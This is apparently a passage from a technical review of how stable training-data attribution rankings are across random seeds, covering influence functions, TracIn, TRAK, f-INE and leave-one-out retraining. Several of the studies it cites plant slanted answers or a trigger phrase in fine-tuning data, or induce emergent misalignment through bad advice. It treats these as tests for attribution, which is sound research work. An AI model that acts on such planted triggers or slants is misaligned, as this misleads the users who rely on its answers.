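Panda and colleagues returned to the question in 2025, using a subset of MNIST and a network with one hidden layer. They reshuffled the training data between runs and calculated the average Jaccard similarity between the sets of examples that an estimator selected. They reported a consistency of 0.567 for influence functions, 0.564 for TracIn, 0.736 for TRAK and 0.938 for their own method, f-INE, on their ICLR 2026 poster.

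f-INE uses the whole course of training. After each pass through the data, it multiplies the query's gradient by the gradients of a random batch that includes the example, and does the same with a batch that excludes it. To remove trends that the products share, it also subtracts the corresponding products from an auxiliary model. Over 100 passes this yields two collections of numbers, one with the example and one without. The score measures how easily one can tell the collections apart, expressed as the distance between two bell curves of standard deviation 1. An example can therefore score highly even if the two averages are similar, provided that the collections differ in some other way, such as a long tail.

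The consistency values are hard to interpret because Panda and colleagues do not say, in the paper or the poster, how large the selected sets are, how they chose them or how many runs they compared. The instructions published with their code cover only the language-model experiments.

The same Jaccard similarity could mean anything from strong agreement to none beyond chance, depending on how much of the pool the sets contain. Two sets of equal size with a Jaccard similarity of 0.567 share 72% of their members. For the top 10% of the pool, that would be strong agreement, more than twice what Karthikeyan and Søgaard found for influence functions with a new data order. But two random sets that each contained 72% of the pool would share that many by chance.

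f-INE was clearly the most consistent of the four estimators if each selected the same number of examples. If each set instead contained all examples above some score, the set sizes could differ between estimators, and so could the agreement expected by chance. The two studies' results also differ for the older methods. Panda and colleagues found influence functions and TracIn equally consistent under reshuffling, whereas Karthikeyan and Søgaard found top-10% overlaps on MNIST of 33% for influence functions and 79% for the checkpoint version of TracIn. The studies used different networks and possibly different selected sets, so the cause of the discrepancy is unclear.

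### Gradients at different weights

Every estimator in the tables evaluates the model at particular weights, and a new run ends at different ones, but different weights can produce the same scores. For example, renumbering a network's hidden units moves nearly every weight to a new position, but it moves the entries of both gradients in the same way, so their product doesn't change. Scores change only when the two networks treat the images differently, for instance when one relies on the thickness of a stroke and the other on the hole in the zero.

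The experiment with starting weights tests part of this explanation. Karthikeyan and Søgaard held the data order fixed, so the starting weights must have caused the disagreement, apart from any hardware randomness. They infer that the weights have this effect by changing what the trained networks respond to. They argue that a fall in loss depends on both the example and the state of the model at that moment, so an influence score has no meaning without the state.

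Changes within a single run support the same view. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tracked influence during training in language models and in a toy model that learns a hierarchy of categories. An example's influence could rise, fall, or change sign as the model moved between stages of learning. If two runs with equal amounts of training reach a stage at different times, the same example could help the model on the query in one run and hurt it in the other. Lee and colleagues compared moments within training, so this extension to separate runs is untested. According to *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025), researchers have largely overlooked the choice of training epoch, although it acts as another setting of the attribution method.

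Some of the information in a ranking does not depend on training. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) applied four estimators to networks with random, untrained weights, including a three-layer network for MNIST and a larger one for a two-class set of colour photographs. TRAK's scores still helped predict the effects of retraining and find flipped labels. Influence functions and TracIn did less well, and representer points were close to random. Similar images have similar gradients even in a random network, so independent runs would have something in common before any training. Representer points seem to get their information almost entirely from the trained weights, but they were among the most reproducible methods in Karthikeyan and Søgaard's experiment. Rankings that depend strongly on training can therefore still be stable, as long as training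 leads to similar representations each time.

### The moment an example is seen

An example that arrives early in training can lower the loss more than an identical example that arrives late, because there is more loss left to remove. *Simfluence* (2023), a method that simulates training runs, represents this with multiplicative influence. Suppose two examples each halve the loss on the query, which starts at 4. The first lowers it to 2 and the second lowers it to 1. Idealised TracIn would assign them credits of 2 and 1, and would reverse the credits if the examples arrived in the opposite order. A method that subtracts a fixed amount for each example cannot represent this, because the amount would be the same in either position.

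Karthikeyan and Søgaard's results for TracIn are the best available test of whether rankings depend on when training visits each example. Only TracIn's idealised version uses this timing. With a new data order on MNIST, the idealised version's overlap was 19%, compared with 79% for the checkpoint version. When the order stayed fixed and the starting weights changed, the overlaps were 55% and 56%. The timing of visits therefore accounts for most of the idealised version's instability. However, the idealised version requires training on one example at a time, which makes the steps noisier and means the two versions may not have scored the same networks.

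Another way to examine timing is to remove an example from a single training step. Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, approximated the effect of such removals on the final model and found that examples had more impact when used early or late in training than in the middle. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) notes that this line of work scores a single occurrence of an example during training, not the example itself. Reshuffling the data therefore changes the true scores, so even a perfect estimator would produce a different ranking.

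Panda and colleagues tried a much smaller change of order. They trained two networks on the same sequence of MNIST images, except that the first two images of class 1 swapped places. They then compared the scores of the image that had originally come first:

| Estimator | Image seen earlier | Image seen later | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 8.65 | 3.42 | 60% |
| TracIn | 9.86 | 3.87 | 61% |
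| TRAK | 6.04 | 3.52 | 42% |
| f-INE | 2.76 | 2.44 | 12% |

Panda and colleagues read this as evidence that older estimators score an image higher when it appears earlier in training. The design is too limited to support that conclusion. Influence functions do not use the training order, so their score can only have changed because the final weights changed. Summers and Dinneen had shown that a tiny change to one starting weight can lead to a substantially different network, so a drop of this size could be ordinary variation between runs that happened to go in the expected direction. A control would repeat the comparison with many images and measure how much the scores vary when the order stays the same.

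It is also unclear how the swap could have affected training. Each update uses the average gradient over a batch, so exchanging two images within a batch can change the update only through rounding. Panda and colleagues give a batch size of 100 for all their models, and the first two images of class 1 in a mixed sequence of digits would normally share a batch.

The small fall for f-INE is partly due to its scale. With 100 passes through the data, its error rates change in steps of 0.01 and a finite score cannot exceed about 4.7, while the other methods' scores have no such limit. The experiment also tracks one image's score, and a 60% fall would not change that image's rank if all the other scores fell by the same proportion.

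### Examples that can stand in for each other

Near-duplicates can make ranks change between runs even if both networks classify every image identically. Karthikeyan and Søgaard illustrate this with a drawing of two classes of points separated by a boundary. Two green triangles lie close together near the boundary. Removing either one hardly moves the boundary, because the other holds it in place, but removing both changes it completely.

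Idealised TracIn may give a higher score to whichever triangle comes first in training, so reshuffling the training data can reverse their order. The checkpoint version of TracIn, representer points, Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos give the two triangles similar scores because their gradients or activations are similar. Very little noise can then swap their ranks. If the cut-off for the top list falls between them, the triangle that makes the list can change from one run to the next.

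The drawing illustrates an argument. Neither Karthikeyan and Søgaard nor Panda and colleagues measured how many of the examples missing from the other list had a close substitute there. Image collections do contain such substitutes. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) estimated influence from 1,000 networks trained on subsets of 20,000 small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. For the images whose top influence stood out least from the rest, the most influential other image appeared to be a near-duplicate.

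One way to test the explanation is to group interchangeable examples and see whether the groups have more stable ranks than their members. *From Behavior to Provenance* did this for models of tabular data, grouping synthetic training tasks by the mechanism that generated them. Grouping raised stability across seeds and checkpoints from 0.85 to 0.91 for influence functions, from 0.80 to 0.84 for TracIn and from 0.78 to 0.84 for TRAK. These gains are consistent but small, and they may still overstate the role of substitutes, because summing scores over a group also averages out noise from other sources. Most of the remaining instability in those models needs a different explanation.

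In the antelope example, the engineer can compare the four images that appear only on her first list with the four that appear only on her second. If they form four pairs of nearly identical photographs, both lists identify the same cause of the error, and she should treat each pair as one item. If they have nothing visible in common, the lists really do disagree.

### Damping and flat directions

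Influence functions had the least stable lists of all the estimators on CoMNIST with new starting weights apart from leave-one-out, and by far the lowest correlations throughout. The inverse Hessian is the likely cause. Its effect is easier to see if one splits the weights into separate directions $v_j$, each with its own curvature $h_j$:

$$I_{\text{IF}}(z_i,q)=\sum_j\frac{\big(v_j^\top\nabla L(q;\theta)\big)\big(v_j^\top\nabla L(z_i;\theta)\big)}{h_j+\lambda}$$

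Each direction contributes the product of the two gradients along it, divided by the curvature plus the damping term. With $\lambda=0.01$, the value that Koh and Liang used, the divisor is 1.01 for a direction with curvature 1 and 0.01 for a flat direction, so the same gradient product counts about 100 times as much along the flat direction. Large networks have many flat or nearly flat directions, as Lee and colleagues note in the appendix to *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*. The training data barely constrain the weights along these directions, so independent runs can differ most where the formula amplifies differences most.

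Curvature can also be negative, because training a neural network rarely ends at a perfect minimum. If $h_j$ is −0.009 in one run, the divisor is 0.001. If it is −0.011 in the next, the divisor is −0.001, and the contribution has the same size but the opposite sign. When a single direction like this dominates the sum, the entire ranking reverses. Reversals in some pairs of runs but not in others could explain why both tables show near-zero correlations but above-chance overlaps. Karthikeyan and Søgaard inverted the exact Hessian, so their scores could have had this problem, though whether they did has to be inferred.

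They observed that small changes in the damping term $\lambda$ changed the scores a lot, though they give no figures. As $\lambda$ grows, the curvatures stop mattering and the influence-function ranking approaches that of Grad-Dot, which uses the same gradients without the Hessian. In their tables, the overlap on MNIST with new starting weights was 59% for Grad-Dot and 26% for influence functions. With a new data order, it was 82% for Grad-Dot and 33% for influence functions. If both methods scored the same networks, the inverse Hessian must account for the difference.

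More damping should therefore make the lists more reproducible, but it also moves the scores away from the leave-one-out effect that influence functions are meant to estimate. Lee and colleagues also tried an alternative, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix. This matrix is derived by treating the network's outputs as a linear function of the weights near their current values. With the usual losses it has no negative curvature, so its divisors cannot change sign, but it still has flat directions, and the analyst still has to choose $\lambda$.

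Training settings matter too. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found that influence estimates matched retraining less closely in deeper networks, where the loss curves more sharply. In one comparison, raising the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, from 0.03 to 0.075 lowered the curvature and raised the Spearman correlation with retraining from 0.47 to 0.72. These correlations measure how accurate the estimates are for a given network. None of these studies varied the weight decay or the damping while measuring agreement between independent runs.

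## Agreement across runs in language models

A new seed often changes less about a language model than about a small image classifier. Most people who work with language models fine-tune them, which means they take a model someone else has pretrained and train it further on a smaller dataset. Two fine-tuning runs start from the same pretrained weights, so they differ mainly in the data order and any newly added weights. Pretraining runs can differ from the first step, but they are expensive, and few groups have repeated one just to change the seed. Most of the evidence therefore comes from fine-tuning, and little of it directly compares two lists of influential examples for the same query.

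### Self-influence in question answering and translation

In 2023, Bejan and colleagues tested whether self-influence is stable in language tasks. Self-influence measures how much removing a training example would raise the model's loss on that same example. If the loss would rise sharply, nothing else in the data supports the example and the model has probably memorised it, so people use self-influence to find mislabelled or otherwise odd examples. It gives one ranking for the whole dataset, not one per query.

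The experiment used two models, each trained twice. The first was LongT5-base, a pretrained model with 220 million weights, fine-tuned on 276,000 Google searches paired with Wikipedia passages (the Natural Questions dataset). The second was a translation model with 60 million weights, trained from scratch on Paracrawl, a collection of 100 million German-English sentence pairs from the web. As a deliberate worst case, the second run of each model changed the batch size, data order and starting weights together, so the results can't show which change mattered most. For LongT5, the new starting weights probably mattered little, because both runs began from the same pretrained model.

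They used TracIn and ABIF, a version of influence functions that keeps only the directions in which the loss curves most. They also tried gradients from different layers:

| Estimator and layers | Natural Questions: top-10% overlap | Spearman | Paracrawl: top-10% overlap | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABIF, first layers | 78% | 0.78 | 41% | 0.73 |
| ABIF, last layers | 88% | 0.93 | 51% | 0.73 |
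| ABIF, all layers | 78% | 0.80 | 45% | 0.77 |
| TracIn, first layers | 80% | 0.94 | 63% | 0.87 |
| TracIn, last layers | 87% | 0.95 | 65% | 0.90 |

Nearly all of the disagreement comes from the models, not from ABIF's own randomness. When Bejan and colleagues recomputed the scores on the same LongT5 model with a new seed for ABIF, about 96% of the examples in the top 10% stayed there.

These lists are much more stable than those Karthikeyan and Søgaard obtained from influence functions, which shared about a third of their top examples at most and had correlations near zero. Bejan and colleagues conclude that self-influence is stable even though influence on other examples is not. There is a good mathematical reason to expect this. With the query equal to the training example, the sum over directions from the previous section becomes

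$$I_{\text{IF}}(z,z)=\sum_j\frac{\big(v_j^\top\nabla L(z;\theta)\big)^2}{h_j+\lambda}$$

When the query is the example itself, every numerator is a square. If the divisors are positive, the terms cannot cancel, and the score depends mostly on the size of the example's gradient. An example that is hard for one run is usually hard for the next. When the query is a different example, some terms are positive and others negative. They can largely cancel, so a small change in a few of them can reorder the list.

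Karthikeyan and Søgaard also used a different estimator. They inverted the full Hessian, including the flat directions where influence functions amplify differences between runs, whereas ABIF leaves those directions out. TracIn is a fairer comparison because it has no inverse Hessian. In the image classifiers, its checkpoint version kept 56 to 79% of the top list for ordinary queries, compared with 63 to 87% for ABIF's self-influence rankings in the language models. This gap is much smaller than the one for influence functions, which suggests that much of ABIF's advantage comes from dropping the flat directions. The comparison is still rough because the tasks and models differ too.

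ABIF's Spearman correlation was nearly the same on Natural Questions with the first layers (0.78) and on Paracrawl with all layers (0.77), but the top-10% overlaps were 78% and 45%. The Gaussian calculation gives about 55% for both. Natural Questions is fairly clean, so a minority of unusual examples may score much higher than the rest. Bejan and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of Paracrawl is noise and consider its overlaps less informative for that reason. With so many bad sentence pairs, the cut-off for the top 10% probably falls within a large group with similar scores.

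When cleaning Paracrawl, Bejan and colleagues improved translations most by removing 90% of the data and training on the 10% with the lowest self-influence. They measured overlap between runs only among the highest scores, not at this cut-off, so it is unclear how much of the retained data would change with a new run.

### Self-influence and prediction churn

Two models can have the same accuracy and still get different test examples wrong. Churn measures this as the share of test examples that exactly one of the two models answers correctly. If only the first model is right on 9% of the test examples and only the second is right on another 10%, the churn is 19%, although their accuracies differ by one percentage point.

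Bejan and colleagues compared churn with the stability of ABIF's rankings on Natural Questions. Besides the two runs described above, they compared LongT5-base with a larger version with 770 million weights, and with a version whose attention is limited to nearby text.

| What differed | Churn | Overlap, first layers | Overlap, last layers | Spearman, first layers | Spearman, last layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
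| Batch size, data order, starting weights | 8.6% | 78% | 88% | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Model size | 12.8% | 68% | 42% | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Attention mechanism | 13.5% | 61% | 42% | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Agreement falls as churn rises, and the researchers infer that unstable models contribute to unstable scores. This is plausible because models that fail on different questions probably also find different training examples hard. But there are only three comparisons, and the two with higher churn also involve different architectures. A new architecture changes the gradients directly, even where the predictions stay the same. When the architecture changed, the last layers went from the most stable choice to the least stable, while churn rose by only four to five points. A better test would train many copies of one architecture and check whether pairs with higher churn also have less similar rankings.

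### Fine-tuning on instructions and advice

Panda and colleagues compared f-INE with LESS on Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned the model on LIMA, a set of instructions with example answers, after adding 50 answers slanted against either Joe Biden or abortion. The queries were ten multiple-choice questions on each topic, which tested whether the model had picked up the slant. They repeated the training with three seeds. The coefficient of variation of the scores across seeds, averaged over the full dataset, was 64% lower for f-INE than for LESS.

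The coefficient ignores the order of the examples, so this figure does not show that f-INE's list of top examples was more stable. The two methods' scores also differ greatly in size. For one slanted story about Biden's childhood, LESS gave a score of 0.04 and f-INE gave 2.64. If those were averages over three runs, a coefficient of 50% would mean a standard deviation of 0.02 for LESS and 1.32 for f-INE.

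Panda and colleagues also counted how many of the slanted examples about Biden each method ranked in its top 20%. On average over the three runs, f-INE's top 20% contained more than 60% of them, and LESS's contained 44%. These averages don't show how much the lists from different runs overlap either. Two lists that each contain 30 of the 50 planted examples could share as few as 10 of them or all 30.

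Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compare rankings more directly in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad data starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Each training set contained 5,900 examples of wrong or unsafe advice about cars, careers or education. They left the pretrained weights unchanged and trained a small set of added weights, called an adapter. They scored the examples across models with a form of Grad-Cos, using a query gradient that represented the harmful answers.

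Paulo and colleagues compared different seeds of the same model and found correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between their scores. They give this range as a baseline for comparing different models and do not separate the effect of the adapter's starting weights from that of the data order. The query may also have varied, because they built it from answers sampled from the fine-tuned model. If each seed had its own sample, some of the disagreement comes from the answers rather than the training.

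In the image classifiers, Grad-Cos had Spearman correlations of 0.82 to 0.96, but the division into two classes inflated those figures. The advice datasets have no such division, since every example is bad advice on the same subject. A correlation of about 0.8 is therefore fairly strong evidence that part of the ranking carries over to a new run, but it is too low for a reliable top list. For Gaussian scores, correlations in this range imply that the top 10% lists share about 52 to 63% of their members, so about 220 to 280 of the 590 examples would change. The tabular models in *From Behavior to Provenance* showed similar stability.

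Reinforcement learning makes such comparisons harder because the model generates its own training examples. It produces several responses, called rollouts, to each prompt and learns from those that earn the highest reward. A new seed produces different rollouts, so the two runs don't share a set of examples to rank.

In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to respond to the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", in three runs with different seeds. He then generated new responses from a saved checkpoint of each run and tested whether attribution scores could pick out the ones containing "QZXBT". He measured the probability that a response with "QZXBT" outranked one without it, after correcting for each response's fluency, with 0.5 being chance.

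| Score | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity with the behaviour's gradient | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Length of the response's gradient | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

Someone who looked only at seed 1 would conclude that cosine similarity works and gradient length does not, and would conclude the opposite from seed 0. Only part of this variation comes from training. When Nautiyal generated another set of responses from the seed 1 checkpoint, the result for cosine similarity fell from 0.62 to 0.53, about as large a change as one might otherwise attribute to the seed. Anyone comparing runs in this setting needs several sets of responses from each model to separate the effect of training from that of generating new responses.

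### Repeated pretraining runs

The PolyPythias are language models that researchers pretrained repeatedly with different seeds and released with 154 checkpoints per run. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida and colleagues used them to compare influence across runs. Their measure has no query. Instead, an example counts as influential if it moved the model towards the weights it had at the end of training. If $\Delta_i$ is the example's own contribution to a training step, $\Delta$ the whole step, $\theta_t$ the weights before it and $\theta^*$ the final weights, the score is

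$$C(z_i)=2\,\Delta_i^\top(\theta^*-\theta_t)-\Delta_i^\top\Delta$$

The first term is large when the example pushes the weights towards their final values, $\theta^*$. The second is a penalty that makes the scores of all the examples in a step add up to the reduction in squared distance to $\theta^*$. Each run has its own final weights, so a new seed changes $\theta^*$ as well as the path the weights take during training.

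Nishida and colleagues compared three training runs at each of two model sizes, 160 million and 410 million weights. Each run had different starting weights and a different data order. For the smaller size, they also used three runs that differed only in starting weights and three that differed only in data order. Between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, they sampled 100 texts from each of 26 subject areas and recorded which areas supplied the top and bottom 5% of scores.

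The broad patterns were similar across seeds. In the larger models, texts on science and computing made up much of the bottom 5% early in training and less of it later. In the smaller models, their share of the bottom 5% grew during training. The exception was seed 3 of the 410-million-weight model. The researchers who released the models had already identified this run as an outlier, with sudden jumps in its loss and poor performance. Such a run is a poor source for an influence ranking, and its loss curve would reveal the problem before anyone computed the scores.

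New starting weights alone hardly changed the patterns. A new data order changed them somewhat more, mainly because one of the three runs had a different mix of subjects in its bottom 5%. Karthikeyan and Søgaard found the reverse for most estimators in image classifiers, and Nguyen and colleagues also found that starting weights mattered more than batch composition. One possible reason for the difference is that language model pretraining usually uses each text only once or a few times, so a new order can move a text from the beginning of training to the end. *Position* (2026), an essay on the study of training dynamics, argues that later data has more influence on the finished model.

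However, the evidence for this difference is weak. Nishida and colleagues judged the similarity of the patterns from graphs, without a numerical measure of agreement. Each top or bottom 5% contains 130 texts, an average of five per subject area, so the shares vary by chance. The graphs reduce this variation by averaging over ten intervals. Changing the data order also changes which texts are in a given interval, which adds sampling noise.

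These results show agreement about kinds of text, not individual examples. Two runs could each have 20 science texts in their bottom 5% and have no texts in common. Even the appendix on starting weights and data order reports only each subject area's share. The runs that differ only in starting weights would allow a direct comparison of individual texts, because they saw the same data in the same order and their checkpoints are public.

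Nishida and colleagues do report overlap at the level of individual texts, but within a single run of a larger model. They replaced the final weights, from step 143,000, with those from an earlier checkpoint and recomputed the scores. With weights from step 140,000, the top 5% kept 97% of its members. With weights from step 70,000, it kept 32%, and the Spearman correlation was −0.17.

Averaging probably explains how the correlation can be negative while the overlap is six times the chance level. Both figures are averaged over five stages of training, two before step 70,000 and three after it. Before that step, the new reference point lies in roughly the same direction as the final weights, so the rankings should largely agree. Afterwards, the model has passed the reference point, which should reverse the rankings. Two perfect agreements and three perfect reversals would give an average correlation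 of −0.2 and an average overlap of 40%, close to the reported values.

No one appears to have published a figure for the top-k overlap between the influential examples of two independently pretrained language models. The closest result is in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces the training examples behind individual components of small language models (14 to 160 million weights). The paper mainly studies induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came next. It reports that the top-ranked examples are "highly consistent" across seeds.

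Randomness "in the pipeline", the stated source of the differences between seeds, could mean new pretraining runs or only new random choices in the attribution, such as the sequences used to test the head. The second reading seems more likely because the method identifies its target by position, for example the head with index 3 in layer 3. A network with new starting weights could develop its induction head elsewhere, so comparing pretraining runs would first require finding the matching head in each model.

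Other recent work on pretraining does not measure agreement across seeds. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words) to test whether influence functions find the relevant examples. They used only one seed for the starting weights at each amount of data, so they could not measure how much the rankings would change with another seed. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) selects the 60,000 most influential sentences, about 2.5% of its corpus, separately for each of its reference models. Given such lists for models that differ only in their seed, computing the overlap would take almost no extra work.

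### Different models on the same data

Some studies compare the lists of most influential examples from different language models. These models differ in size, pretraining data or architecture as well as in random seed, so the comparisons do not isolate the seed's effect.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, fine-tuned four models on the same data. For each model, they ranked the examples by their influence on whether the model declines to answer questions that have no reliable answer, then took the 1,600 examples at each end of the ranking. Each set was 2.5% of the data, so two unrelated sets would share about 2.5% of their examples. OLMo2-1B and OLMo2-7B, two sizes of one model family, shared 41.5% of their top examples and 49.5% of their bottom examples.

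This is more agreement than it may seem, because the lists are short. For Gaussian scores, overlaps of this size correspond to correlations of about 0.78 and 0.84, which is the range Paulo and colleagues found between seeds of a single model. Luo and colleagues did not compare seeds, so it is unclear how many of the unshared examples would also have differed between two fine-tuning runs of OLMo2-1B.

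Gemma3-4B is from a different family than the other three models. Its bottom list shared 12.5 to 15.2% of its members with their top lists, five to six times the chance level. According to the influence scores, some examples that should encourage the other models to decline would therefore discourage Gemma3-4B from declining.

Paulo and colleagues found less agreement between different models than between seeds of the same model. For most pairs of models, the correlation was 0.3 to 0.6 on the advice about cars, and some pairs had negative correlations on the advice about careers and education. Training noise lowers these correlations. If two seeds of the same model correlate at 0.8, dividing the correlations between models by 0.8 estimates what they would be without that noise, which is about 0.38 to 0.75 for the advice about cars. Most of the disagreement therefore reflects real differences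 between the models.

Paulo and colleagues also tested the lists by retraining. Removing the 20% of examples that OLMo 3 7B's own scores ranked highest lowered its rate of harmful answers on the career data from about 45% to 40%, while removing the lowest 20% raised it to almost 55%. The gap was generally smaller when they chose the examples with another model's scores. They conclude that the models' scores broadly match on which examples are harmful but differ on which are the most and least influential.

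One model's ranking can still be useful for other models. Luo and colleagues used OLMo2-1B's ranking to choose which training answers to rewrite for the other three models. This generally changed their behaviour more than rewriting randomly chosen answers did. The effect was sometimes weaker and sometimes stronger than with each model's own ranking.

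## Whether retraining gives a reproducible ground truth

One way to check two conflicting lists of influential examples is to delete an example, retrain the model and see what changes. Researchers also test estimators this way and treat the result as the correct answer. But retraining involves the same kinds of random choices as the original training, so its result can change with the seed too. When an estimator and a retraining experiment disagree, the error may be in the experiment.

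### Three targets

Retraining can supply three different ground truths. One is fixed-seed leave-one-out influence, $I_s(z_i,q)$, which compares runs with and without the example $z_i$ that share all their random choices, $s$. Another is expected leave-one-out influence, $\mathbb{E}_s[I_s(z_i,q)]$, which averages this over seeds. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) adopts this second definition because a single retraining is so noisy. It describes the quantity as an average treatment effect, which a clinical trial estimates by averaging over patients. Mlodozeniec and colleagues call the same quantity, with the opposite sign, "mean influence" in their distributional framework.

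The remaining target involves removing many examples at once. Let $f_q(S,s)$ be the model's output on the query after training on a random subset $S$ of the data. The expected output is

$$F_q(S)=\mathbb{E}_s[f_q(S,s)]$$

Retraining on subsets of the training data gives a value for each subset rather than a score for each example. One can still test attribution scores by adding up the scores of the examples in each subset and checking whether the sums predict the retrained models' outputs.

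A ranking can be exactly right for fixed-seed influence and still change with the seed. Suppose that only three seeds exist, and that removing each of three training images raises the loss on the query by these amounts:

| Image removed | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.06 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.01 |

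With seed 1, image A is the most helpful and image B the least. With seed 2, B is the most helpful and A is harmful. Both rankings are correct, because removing A has a different effect in each run. The average effects across the two seeds, which matter for training a new model, rank B first even though it comes last with seed 1.

### Leave-one-out lists from different runs

Karthikeyan and Søgaard measured how much leave-one-out rankings change, using the same small networks and comparisons as for the estimators. A single ranking took about 1,000 retrainings on MNIST and 800 on CoMNIST. They then repeated the procedure after changing one aspect of training. The last row of the table compares averages over two separate groups of 20 networks.

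| What differed | MNIST: top-10% overlap | Spearman | Pearson | CoMNIST: top-10% overlap | Spearman | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 18.8% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 11.6% | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Data order | 16.6% | 0.05 | 0.11 | 10.3% | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Batch size | 27.4% | 0.12 | 0.15 | 13.2% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Starting weights and data order | 17.5% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 10.3% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
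| Two averages over 20 networks | 25.8% | 0.13 | 0.60 | 9.8% | −0.01 | 0.01 |

On CoMNIST, the leave-one-out lists agree little more than the 10% expected by chance, and averaging over 20 networks does not help. There is some agreement on MNIST, where the averaged scores have a Pearson correlation of 0.60 but a Spearman correlation of only 0.13. This suggests that a few images have large effects that recur from run to run, while the order of the rest is mostly noise.

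Karthikeyan and Søgaard conclude that leave-one-out influence cannot serve as a gold standard for neural networks. They cite its instability, and also argue that removing an example changes every state of the model after the point where training would first have used it, so the difference in loss includes the effects of these later changes as well as the example's own contribution. This is a good reason not to read the score as the example's own contribution to training. It is a weaker objection if the goal is to know what deleting the example would do, because the later changes are part of the effect of deletion.

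Expected leave-one-out influence is an average over all seeds, so it is a fixed number for each example. The results show that one retraining per image measures it badly and that 20 may not be enough, but the table doesn't show that the quantity itself is unstable.

### How many runs a single removal needs

Suppose that the loss on the query varies between runs with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that removing an example shifts the average loss by $\delta$. If the runs with and without the example share a seed, their losses may be correlated. Call this correlation $\rho$. The fixed-seed influence then varies across seeds with variance

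$$\operatorname{Var}_s(I_s)=2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

For the average over $R$ seeds to stand out from the noise by two standard errors, one needs about

$$R=8\,(1-\rho)\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

With independent seeds ($\rho=0$) and a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, that comes to 800 runs with the example and 800 without it. The runs on the full data can be reused for every example, but removing each example requires another 800 runs.

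Sharing seeds reduces the number only if the two runs stay similar throughout training. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, even a tiny change to one starting weight made runs diverge, and removing an example is a bigger disturbance. In a network this sensitive, $\rho$ could be low even if the runs share every random choice, and the fixed-seed score would contain nearly as much noise as a comparison between unrelated runs.

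*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) ran a leave-one-out check on GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million weights, using 50 seeds and 51 training runs per seed, or 2,550 runs in total. Runs with the same seed had the same starting weights and batches, and *LoRIF* averaged the results over seeds.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues showed that averaging over enough runs can recover the expected effect even without shared seeds. They trained a small network on a dataset of concrete strength, retrained it with one example removed at a time, and compared the outputs with those predicted by an attribution method. For individual runs the correlation was close to zero, because the distributions of outputs for different removed examples overlapped almost completely. But the averages differed very slightly, and the correlation between actual and predicted averages rose towards 90% as the number of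 seeds reached the hundreds.

Noise in the measured retraining averages limits their correlation with any prediction to the square root of their reliability, so a correlation near 0.9 implies a reliability of at least about 0.8. Expected leave-one-out influence can therefore be a reproducible ground truth, at least for a small network on a small dataset, but this took hundreds of runs per example.

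### Testing each pair of images

In 2023, Nguyen and colleagues examined the same problem for each pair of a training image and a test image. Their main network had two convolutional layers. They trained it separately on 150 MNIST digits from three classes (MNIST3) and on 500 CIFAR-10 images. They used 900 test images for MNIST3, which gave 135,000 pairs, and 500 for CIFAR-10, which gave 250,000.

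For each dataset, with and without each training image, they took the last five checkpoints from each of ten runs. They then used a t-test to check whether the average influence $\bar\tau$ differed from zero. With $T=50$ checkpoints on each side and $v$ the variance of the loss difference over all $T^2=2{,}500$ pairings, the size of the test statistic is

$$|t|=\frac{|\bar\tau|}{\sqrt{v/T^2}}$$

A large value gives a small p-value, which means that an average this far from zero would be unlikely if only noise were present. In one version of the experiment the ten runs had different starting weights, and in the other they had the same starting weights but different batches. These are the p-values for leave-one-out influence, averaged over all pairs:

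| What varied | MNIST3 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.331 | 0.692 |
| Batches only | 0.025 | 0.487 |

The appendix gives 0.623 instead of 0.487 for what appears to be the same CIFAR-10 experiment. With either figure, the p-values are lower when only the batches vary, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that starting weights are the greater source of noise. The evidence is clear on MNIST3. On CIFAR-10, the gap could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.2. The CIFAR-10 networks also classified only about 37% of the test images correctly, so those results come from models that had largely memorised their 500 training images.

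### What a mean p-value can show

The average p-values can be used to compare settings that use the same test and the same number of runs, but they do not show what share of pairs has a reproducible influence. A mean of 0.331 could come from pairs that all have p-values near 0.331, or from a third of pairs with p-values near 1 and two thirds with p-values near 0.

A p-value also depends on the amount of data. Nguyen and colleagues found that leave-one-out influence looked more stable as they added checkpoints, as one would expect of any effect that is not exactly zero. By their formula, an average influence reaches the usual 5% significance threshold once it exceeds about 4% of the standard deviation between pairings. An effect that small would count as significant here but be too small to see in a comparison of two single runs.

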